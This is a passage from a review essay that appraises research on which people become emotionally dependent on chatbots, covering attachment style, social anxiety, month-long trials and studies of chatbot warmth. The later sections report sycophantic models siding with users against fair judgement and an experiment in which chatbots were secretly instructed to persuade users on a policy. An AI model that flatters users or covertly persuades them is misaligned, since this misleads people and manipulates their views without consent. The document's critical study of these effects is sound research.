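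Wang and colleagues looked for similar differences among people using ordinary ChatGPT. They surveyed 168 users aged 18 to 25 who had used it at least ten times in the previous two weeks. The table shows how each attachment dimension predicted their answers, after adjusting for age, gender and frequency of use ("n.s." means not significant).

| | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
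| Emotional engagement | 0.43 | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| Trust in ChatGPT's accuracy | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Reported changes in behaviour | 0.19 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Feeling more capable | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Worry about relying on it too much | 0.18 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) |

The paper describes these coefficients as standardised, but their margins of error vary too much from row to row for that to be likely. They more likely show the difference in points on the five-point answer scale for each point on the seven-point attachment scale. If so, two users who differ by two points in attachment anxiety would differ by nearly 0.9 points in emotional engagement, which covers feeling understood by ChatGPT and finding relief in telling it personal things.

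Wang and colleagues conclude that anxious users are vulnerable because they trust ChatGPT more and follow its suggestions more, without worrying more about depending on it. But the questions about behaviour asked whether people had changed their writing style, their way of learning or their professional communication, so they don't show that anxious users take ChatGPT's advice about a relationship or a medicine. The estimated link between anxiety and worry was also positive, so a larger sample might well have shown that anxious users worry more.

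The researchers also had nearly 20,000 short messages from the chat histories of 105 people. Anxious users sent no more messages than others did (a correlation of 0.05), so a company probably couldn't identify them by heavy use alone. But they used more emotional words (0.31) and more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28). Of 100 messages sampled from highly anxious users, 59 asked for help with homework or technical tasks and 13 expressed something personal, such as "Can you please love me?"

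### Does insecurity raise or lower trust?

The result on trust contradicts earlier work. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Omri Gillath and colleagues found that insecurely attached people trusted AI less. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) summarises their experiments, in which cues that evoked a feeling of security raised people's trust in AI and cues that evoked attachment anxiety lowered it. *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy* (Guglielmucci and Di Basilio, 2025) reports that merely pleasant cues did not raise trust, so a good mood doesn't explain the effect of the security cues.

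Gillath's experiments are the best evidence of cause because the researchers chose which participants to make feel secure or anxious. But they changed a temporary feeling, and a lasting attachment style may work differently. Someone who is anxious about abandonment might distrust an unfamiliar technology but still come to trust a chatbot that has repeatedly comforted her. The samples also differ, because Wang and colleagues recruited only regular ChatGPT users, which left out most anxious people who distrusted it.

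Neither result shows that anxious people are more susceptible to a particular kind of chatbot, because the researchers did not vary the chatbot. The breakup trial compared people who had a chatbot's help with people who did not, and neither attachment dimension significantly changed how much the chatbot helped.

### Attachment avoidance

Avoidant users of ChatGPT trusted it less and felt it had improved their abilities less, as the table shows. They were no more or less emotionally engaged with it than other people. On average, avoidant people don't seem especially drawn to a chatbot as a confidant.

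Loneliness may change how attachment style shapes bonds with chatbots. Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 people who used AI companions, recruited mainly from online Replika communities. More than half talked to their companion several times a day. Participants rated their intimacy with their companion by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as that it cared deeply for them. Across the whole sample, lonelier people reported slightly more intimacy (β = 0.134). Older people also reported more intimacy, and age was a stronger predictor than loneliness (β = 0.270).

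The overall result was weak, but secure and insecure people differed. Among people high in anxiety, avoidance or both, loneliness was associated with more intimacy (0.248). Among secure people it was associated with less (−0.169), but this result was not statistically significant (p = .084), so there was no clear association for them. When the researchers divided the insecure group further, the coefficients implied a slope of about 0.40 for avoidant people, 0.26 for those high on both dimensions and 0.10 for anxious people.

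This fits the idea that avoidant people want closeness but find it too risky with other humans. However, the avoidant group had only about 28 people, all of whom had already chosen to use a companion, so avoidant people who found the idea repellent would not have been in the sample. The paper also reports splitting people at the median, yet only 27% of the sample counted as high in avoidance, so the cut-off must have been somewhere else, and a different one could give a different pattern.

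In a larger survey, Guglielmucci and Di Basilio asked 735 psychology students in Rome how willing they were to have psychotherapy from an AI without a human psychologist. They conclude that people with avoidant attachment styles are more inclined towards AI therapy, but their results point slightly the other way. The odds of a more willing answer were 0.945 times as high for each extra point of fearful avoidance (wanting closeness but expecting rejection) and 0.952 times as high for each extra point of dismissing avoidance (denying any need for closeness), though neither result was significant (p = .34 and .37). Another table marks both as highly significant, but those estimates are also below 1.

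Students who feared sharing personal details with a professional were a little more willing to have AI therapy, with odds 1.086 times as high per point (p = .001). The analysis held this fear constant when estimating the effect of attachment style, which may have hidden some of the effect of avoidance, since fear of sharing is part of what makes people avoidant. The survey also didn't measure willingness to see a human therapist, so it couldn't distinguish students who would refuse any therapy from those who would insist on a human.

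Interviews give a clearer picture of how an avoidant person might use a chatbot. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* is based on interviews with only seven undergraduates in romantic relationships, of whom three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant, one as a mixture and none as anxious. The secure students used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts before talking to their partners. The avoidant students were more likely to use it instead of talking to their partners, and one admitted using it "as a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable".

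Students of every attachment style liked being able to talk without being judged, so that appeal isn't specific to avoidant people. The interviews may also have exaggerated the differences between styles, because the interviewers explained the styles and asked each student to choose one before asking about AI. A student who has just called himself avoidant is likely to describe his use of ChatGPT in a way that fits.

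### Is social anxiety a separate predictor?

Social anxiety is a persistent fear of being judged badly by other people. It overlaps with attachment anxiety, but one can occur without the other. A woman may dread parties but feel sure of her husband, while a confident salesman may panic whenever his girlfriend is slow to reply. The woman might turn to a chatbot because she is afraid of looking stupid if she asks a colleague, and the salesman might ask it whether his girlfriend is about to leave him.

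Some studies also link social anxiety to reliance on chatbots. Hedrih's *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (2023) describes an early study in which socially anxious people tended to be lonelier and to ruminate more, and then turned to chatbots for relief. In *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues tested whether social anxiety and self-control connect loneliness to problematic use in 400 undergraduates. In Shen, Liu and Yan's *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026), a survey of 395 Chinese adults, socially anxious people relied more on chatbots for information, comfort and everyday decisions. This link was somewhat weaker among people who felt supported by friends and family.

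Few researchers have measured both attachment anxiety and social anxiety in the same people. Heng and Zhang did not measure social anxiety, and Shen and colleagues did not measure attachment, so either result could partly reflect the trait left out. *The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots* reports a survey of 534 people that measured both. Anxious attachment was linked to problematic use through both social anxiety and empathy with the chatbot. Avoidant attachment was linked to it mainly through social anxiety and had no significant relation to empathy.

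If that is right, anxiously attached people feel something for the chatbot, whereas avoidant people mostly use it to get away from others. But the analysis assumes that attachment style comes first and leads to social anxiety. A shy teenager whose classmates repeatedly reject her could develop social anxiety first, which then shapes her attachment style. It is therefore uncertain how much each trait contributes on its own.

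### Are these bonds attachment or addiction?

Everything so far assumes that people can become attached to a chatbot in something like the psychological sense. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues dispute this in a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined what researchers had measured in 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They found that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

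Their objection depends on strict definitions of attachment and addiction. For attachment, they look for the four functions that the father in the park performed for his daughter. Using a chatbot often, enjoying its company or thinking of it as human would not be enough. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of the surveyed students who used Replika felt moderately or highly supported by it. That suggests Replika comforted them, but it doesn't show that it made them more confident in exploring the world. For addiction, the reviewers look for loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night may meet none of these criteria.

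The reviewers had to reconstruct their set of studies because the records of the original literature search had not survived, and they don't claim that the set is complete. The lack of proof in 12 studies also isn't evidence that people don't become attached.

De Freitas argues the opposite, that users of AI companions show all four functions. Much of his evidence comes from his own studies with colleagues. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. When Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and many longed to have the old companion back. When asked to imagine losing their companion, users expected to mourn it more than any other technology but less than a pet. De Freitas also counts the brief relief from loneliness in his experiments as evidence of a safe haven.

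The evidence of mourning is the most persuasive, because people don't usually grieve for a product they can easily replace. The evidence for a secure base is the weakest, as De Freitas accepts. He cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions, but people can practise with a chatbot without being attached to it. He also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students without one. This fits the theory better, although they may have felt that way simply because the chatbot encouraged them to take part in things.

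Part of the disagreement may come from treating all chatbots alike. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about, so what is true of devoted Replika users may not be true of most people who talk to chatbots.

Researchers don't agree on how to use the word "addiction" either. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* applies it to escapist role-play, companionship and endless questioning. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour an addiction framework, whereas Shen and colleagues warn that a high score on their dependence scale doesn't mean someone is addicted or even harmed. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new category for lasting emotional bonds with responsive technology, separate from both addiction and one-sided ties to celebrities. A new category avoids the dispute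 over definitions, but researchers would still need to show that it predicts something the existing ones don't.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found similar confusion in 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some researchers treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, others distinguished them, and one study of "reliance" was really about emotional bonds. When Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by the questions in their questionnaires, anxious attachment was associated with emotional dependence, and social anxiety with compulsive use. The two kinds of anxiety may lead to different problems, but the results come from different studies of different people.

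### What survives if the bonds are not attachment?

The dispute matters less for predicting who is affected than it might seem, because "attachment" has two meanings in this research. Attachment style is a characteristic of the user, which the usual questionnaires measure by asking about romantic partners. Attachment to a chatbot is a supposed result of using one. Impram and colleagues object to the second.

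Most of the findings on attachment anxiety therefore hold. People who worry about being abandoned by a partner reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT and more trust in it, whatever we call their relationship with it. In Heng and Zhang's survey, they also reported more difficulty cutting down, though this would count as a complaint about their habits rather than a sign of addiction. The link between loneliness and intimacy among insecurely attached users of companion chatbots also holds, because Ciriello and colleagues measured how close people felt and did not test for an attachment bond. Gillath's experiments are unaffected because they concerned trust.

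Heng and Zhang's explanation for their result is harder to defend. Their four questions about an emotional bond don't cover a secure base or separation distress, so the answers can't establish that anxious users overuse chatbots because those users have found a new attachment figure. Suggestions for treatment would also lose some support. Wang and colleagues propose that designers borrow techniques from attachment-based therapy, such as grounding exercises before an emotional conversation continues. Such techniques might still calm an anxious user, but there would be less reason to expect a chatbot to make anyone more secure.

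## Who became dependent in month-long experiments?

Surveys of existing users do not show whether insecurity came before or after dependence on a chatbot. Two large trials measured people before and after several weeks of conversations. MIT and OpenAI ran one, and researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran the other.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues had 981 people use a version of ChatGPT for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants discussed personal matters, some discussed impersonal questions, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about anything. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per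 day, so average use was fairly light.

The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use at the start and end of the month. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, described several differences between the conditions; for example, personal conversations seemed to leave people lonelier but less dependent. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier differences are now weak evidence.

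A month of using ChatGPT may still have changed people. All nine groups had a chatbot, so comparing them couldn't reveal a harm or benefit that they shared. The first version also reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but there was no group without a chatbot to show whether that would have happened anyway.

People who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month with consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use could have caused this, or people who were becoming dependent could have used the chatbot more. The year-long surveys in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* suggest that isolation and chatbot use can each slightly increase the other. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, which accounts for those who were already lonely or dependent but not for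 anything that happened during the month. For example, a man who lost his job in the second week might have seen fewer people, talked to the chatbot more and ended up lonelier, even if the chatbot did him no harm.

Results for the average participant may also not apply to the people most at risk. Alongside the trial, OpenAI studied real ChatGPT conversations and found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority. Even among heavy users, only a small group had many emotionally expressive conversations.

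### Which participants became lonelier or more dependent?

In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues also explored which personal characteristics were associated with worse outcomes. The table shows some of the significant results, all adjusted for participants' starting scores on each outcome.

| Characteristic | When measured | Outcome after four weeks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
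| Tendency to become attached to others | Start | Loneliness | 0.11 |
| Emotional avoidance | Start | Loneliness | 0.07 |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | Start | Emotional dependence | 0.12 |
| Age | Start | Emotional dependence | 0.02 |
| Trust in the chatbot | End | Emotional dependence | 0.13 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | End | Emotional dependence | 0.04 |

These coefficients are probably in raw points, although the paper labels them β, because a standardised coefficient of 0.02 would hardly be significant with 981 people. Each extra point of trust would then go with 0.13 extra points on the five-point dependence scale. If the figure for age is per year, a 60-year-old would finish about 0.6 points more dependent than a 30-year-old who started with the same score. That is more than the difference between people four points apart in trust. Ciriello and colleagues also found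 that older users of companion chatbots reported more intimacy with them.

The attachment score predicted loneliness, but it was not among the significant predictors of dependence or problematic use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys in which anxiously attached people reported more problematic use, because Fang and colleagues describe a high score as a strong tendency to become attached to other people, which someone can have without fearing abandonment. Emotional avoidance, a tendency to shy away from one's own emotions, also differs from attachment avoidance, so neither result is a clear test of attachment style.

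Trust is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it at the end, when dependence could already have raised it. Earlier use of companion chatbots doesn't have this problem, since participants reported it at the start. But whatever led people to use companion apps such as Character.AI might also have made them depend on ChatGPT.

This evidence doesn't show that any of these characteristics moderates the chatbot's effects. Researchers can't assign people an attachment style, and people who attach easily to others might have become lonelier that month without any chatbot. The analyses were also exploratory, and there were enough of them that a few could have reached significance by chance. The summary of the October revision repeats the findings on trust and on seeing the chatbot as a friend, but doesn't mention attachment.

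The first version came closer to testing susceptibility by checking whether people's starting scores changed the effect of the assigned chatbot. Among people who were already quite dependent, those assigned the engaging voice finished less dependent than those assigned text (−0.13). Personal conversations were also associated with lower dependence in this group (−0.08). Someone worried about vulnerable users would probably have predicted the opposite. The revised paper found no significant effects of the conditions, so these results support running another trial, not giving dependent users a more engaging voice.

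People with high initial scores for loneliness, dependence or problematic use also tended to score lower at the end, which Fang and colleagues suggest may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on an unusually bad day will probably score closer to their average the next time. So a study that followed only the most dependent people, without a comparison group, would tend to find that they had improved.

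### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

Fang and colleagues compared different voices and topics. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user's life, while a relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

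A language model represents the text of a conversation internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold replies more likely. The researchers scaled the vector *v* by a number *λ*, changing the internal numbers from *a* to *a* + *λv*. They used five values of *λ*, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

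Written instructions to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. The researchers tested this with simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through. Chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while steered chatbots, tested at a slightly stronger setting than the trial used, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. With written instructions, a participant who disliked a cold chatbot might have persuaded it to be friendly, and so received a different treatment from the one assigned.

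The vector changed the model's sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of merit) as well as its warmth. Raising the setting from −1.5 to +1.5 increased the model's score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of these chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within the main trial.

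### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but some smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

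After the first conversation, participants found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. They had tired a little of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first.

Sadness, by contrast, was about 6 points higher on average with warm chatbots. It rose over the month in every condition, slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily growing need. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, particularly if it was warm, whereas we would expect people in a deepening friendship to feel more understood.

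Liking, sadness and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest chatbot put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of 0.28.

Because people may say they are sad out of politeness, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra, unpaid time, but 44% did it. They had reported much more sadness than those who finished immediately (65.6 compared with 35.9). However, warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot fairly often. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with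 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That description is stronger than the measure supports, because the classification used only the direction of each trend. A participant whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would belong to this group, even though they would not be emotionally dependent in any ordinary sense.

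The 23% figure is not surprisingly high. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The useful evidence comes from comparing this share between the randomly assigned chatbots.

### What does a number needed to harm of 23 mean?

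Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person would show the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. This figure, called the number needed to harm, is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups, so the difference was about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot fitted the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one.

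Emotional conversations also led to one more person fitting the pattern for every 23 people, compared with political ones. Comparing emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a cold one, the figure was one more for every 11. That is a difference of 9 percentage points, probably about 27% compared with 18%. Most of the people who fitted the pattern in the first group would presumably have fitted it in the second too.

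The evidence is stronger for the combination (p = .002) than for warmth alone (p = .025). Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A more usual two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .05 for warmth alone.

Talking to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month had no significant effect on people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 SDs), but no worse than people who had only a single session. Kirk and colleagues suggest that they missed out on a benefit of the political conversations rather than suffering direct harm. Warmth increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, so harm could still develop later if they do seek it.

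A number needed to harm can't identify who is susceptible. Imagine 23 people who switch from a cold chatbot to a warm one. The switch might raise everyone's risk by about 4 percentage points, or it might be certain to affect one person, who has few friends and a great fear of rejection, and leave the other 22 unaffected. Both cases give a figure of 23, but a company would need to respond to them very differently. The trial's overall percentages can't distinguish between them, because each participant had only one level of warmth and nobody can observe how they would have reacted to another.

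To find out, researchers would need to test for moderators, and Kirk and colleagues had some of the data. They measured loneliness, social contacts, depression and anxiety before the first conversation, but their main text reports no test of whether any of these changed the effect of warmth. They also divided people into sceptics (44%) and enthusiasts (56%) by their earlier views on friendly AI, and the average effects remained when they adjusted for this. An uneven mix of sceptics and enthusiasts therefore doesn't explain the results, but warmth may still have had more effect on the enthusiasts.

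The trial had about 1,600 people talk to either a warm or a cold chatbot, which made it large enough to be worth testing whether loneliness changes the effect. I calculate roughly that a sample of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SDs in the effect for every SD of loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano's study of Replika users was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

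### Do motives and early behaviour predict better than traits?

People's reasons for using a chatbot may be more informative than their personality. The evidence comes from a smaller but longer experiment, which Chandra and colleagues describe in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In 2024, they followed 149 people for five weeks, asking 89 of them to use an AI tool for social and emotional conversations while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group, but dependence did not measurably increase in either group. Five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, or people may become attached to a chatbot without needing it.

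Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people again a year later. At the end of the original experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escaping stress or responsibilities, having company, being entertained, and finding information or improving their abilities. In the follow-up, they answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether they were preoccupied with AI or let it interfere with work or sleep.

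People with stronger motives of any of the four kinds reported more problematic use a year later. This link was explained mainly by what they used AI for, and less by how often they used it. Those who used AI to manage their feelings or work through difficulties had more problems. This was true even for practical motives. Someone might start using a chatbot to plan a job search and later use it every night to calm down about being unemployed.

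By contrast, age was the only personal characteristic Suh and colleagues tested that reliably predicted problematic use. Loneliness, impulsivity, mental-health status, gender, education and how much people used AI at the start did not.

The lack of a detected link with loneliness is only weak evidence that none exists, because 114 people are too few to detect a small correlation reliably. If the true correlation were 0.19, as in the Chinese survey of companion users, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. The finding also doesn't show that motives predict dependence better than loneliness does, because one of two similarly strong predictors can be statistically significant while the other is not.

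The motives may also have been partly a result of using AI. Participants rated them after the five-week experiment, during which more than half had talked to a chatbot about their feelings at the researchers' request. Their motivation to use AI for entertainment had risen by 23 percentage points. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in the follow-up, so they couldn't adjust for problems people already had in 2024. Someone who was already struggling to control their use would probably have reported strong motives too.

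The role of emotional use is less certain still, because the questionnaires overlapped. Suh and colleagues kept the part of the original problematic-use scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher on problematic use almost by definition. The researchers left out the questions about feeling anxious or irritable without access and failing to cut down, because a separate measure of dependence included similar questions. Their result is about problematic use in a broad sense and may not apply to emotional dependence.

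The larger trials give more support to early behaviour as a predictor of dependence. In the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, people who started the month one point above average on problematic use tended to finish about 0.72 points above average. Earlier use of companion chatbots also predicted later problematic use, but the coefficient was only 0.04. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third of people had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so. Participants who felt sadder when conversations ended also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future (coefficient 0.504).

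These predictors perform well partly because they are early versions of the outcome. Someone who finds it hard to stop using a chatbot in June will often still find it hard in July. Early behaviour therefore helps identify who is likely to have problems, but it doesn't explain why those people developed the habit while others with the same chatbot did not. Loneliness or attachment anxiety could still be the reason, even if it adds little to a prediction once researchers know how a person already behaves. To compare traits and motives fairly, a study would need to measure both before people had much experience of chatbots, then follow several thousand of them for a year or more. People with so little experience are becoming harder to find, since a third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample already use AI for support.

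## Do traits matter more than what the chatbot does?

Loneliness and attachment anxiety may help explain why some people find a chatbot hard to give up. But people also respond to what the chatbot does, and a company can quickly change that for every user. If a flattering chatbot misleads nearly everyone by about the same amount, traits like loneliness and introversion matter much less.

### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

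The best evidence for this view concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

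The researchers then ran three experiments on how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read an AI reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour, in a warm or neutral tone. In the second, 801 people read similar replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

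Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic chatbot and those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
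| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Judging from the margins of error in the live experiment, these differences were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

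Neither a warm tone nor the stated author significantly changed either rating. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery. The critical chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to regard the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", so the comparison combines the effects of approval and criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Those outcomes differ from feeling in the right, but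 the result suggests that some of the gap in the table came from the criticism.

### Were some people more susceptible to sycophancy?

The first version of the paper, posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), details the moderator tests for the first and third experiments. The researchers tested whether age, gender, race, attitude to AI, experience with AI or any of the Big Five traits changed the effect of sycophancy. They ran about 22 tests for each outcome, so they corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

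Only attitude to AI remained significant after the correction. In the imagined disputes, sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by an extra 0.31 points for each point on the attitude scale. In the live experiment, the interaction between sycophancy and attitude was not significant even before correction (p = .081). The conclusion in the 2025 version is that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, which became "almost anyone" in the 2026 version.

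The results for willingness to repair make attitude to AI look more important than this conclusion suggests. For each extra point of positive attitude, the effect of sycophancy was 0.21 points stronger in the imagined disputes and 0.20 points stronger in the live chats. Neither result was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. But the estimates are almost identical in two separate samples, and pooling them gives a p-value of about .0002, which remains significant after correction for 22 tests. In the live experiment, someone two points above average in attitude would have lost nearly twice as much willingness to repair as the average person.

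But participants reported their attitude to AI at the end, so a chatbot that had just persuaded them may also have improved their opinion of AI. The same problem affects another moderator in the 2026 version. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered their adviser objective. But participants judged this after reading its reply, and those who had just accepted a flattering verdict had a reason to call it objective.

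Even if no moderator had been significant, that wouldn't have shown that almost everyone is susceptible. Like the number needed to harm, an average can't show whether the effect was spread evenly. The moderator tests could detect an uneven effect only if it was related to one of the measured characteristics. The questionnaires covered extraversion but not loneliness, need for cognition or attachment style.

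### Do people differ in large persuasion experiments?

Political persuasion experiments have much larger samples. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people discuss policy issues or charitable giving with language models and human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

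The researchers then tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed the models' advantage over human persuaders. Two did after correction: initial agreement with the policy and knowledge of the issue. The advantage was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. It was also slightly larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). The advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups tested, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

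These tests compare AI with humans, so they can't show who is most susceptible to AI. Suppose a model moves one listener by 20 points and another by 8, while a human debater moves them by 14 and 2. The model's advantage is 6 points with both listeners, even though it moves the first two and a half times as far. A trait that makes people easier for anyone to persuade would not show up in this comparison.

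The same experiments also tested the models' design directly. The models normally sent replies of about 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held them to about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, which was typical of the debaters, the models lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That loss is more than twice the difference associated with knowledge of the issue and slightly less than the 5-point difference associated with prior agreement, although people who already agree have less room to move.

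The setting can matter more than either the user's traits or what the chatbot does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

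One reason for the gap was that basic income seldom came up. Four in ten users of the secretly persuasive chatbot never encountered the subject. Exposure also depended on the user, since people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest. But they weren't persuaded more, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

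Velez and colleagues also found that the secret persuasion moved people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 SDs and those who had not by 0.021 SDs, but the difference was not significant (p = .38). Based on that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13 SDs. The upper end is more than three times the average effect, so trust may make no difference or a large one.

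Differences between studies also seem to depend on the system and the setting. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the AI model, the type of conversation and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies in how persuasive AI was compared with humans. None of the three was significant alone, though, and with only 12 estimates from seven studies, an analysis that combines them can fit the data well by chance. The meta-analysis also compared whole studies, so it can't show how much individual participants differed.

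### Coppock's argument for persuasion in parallel

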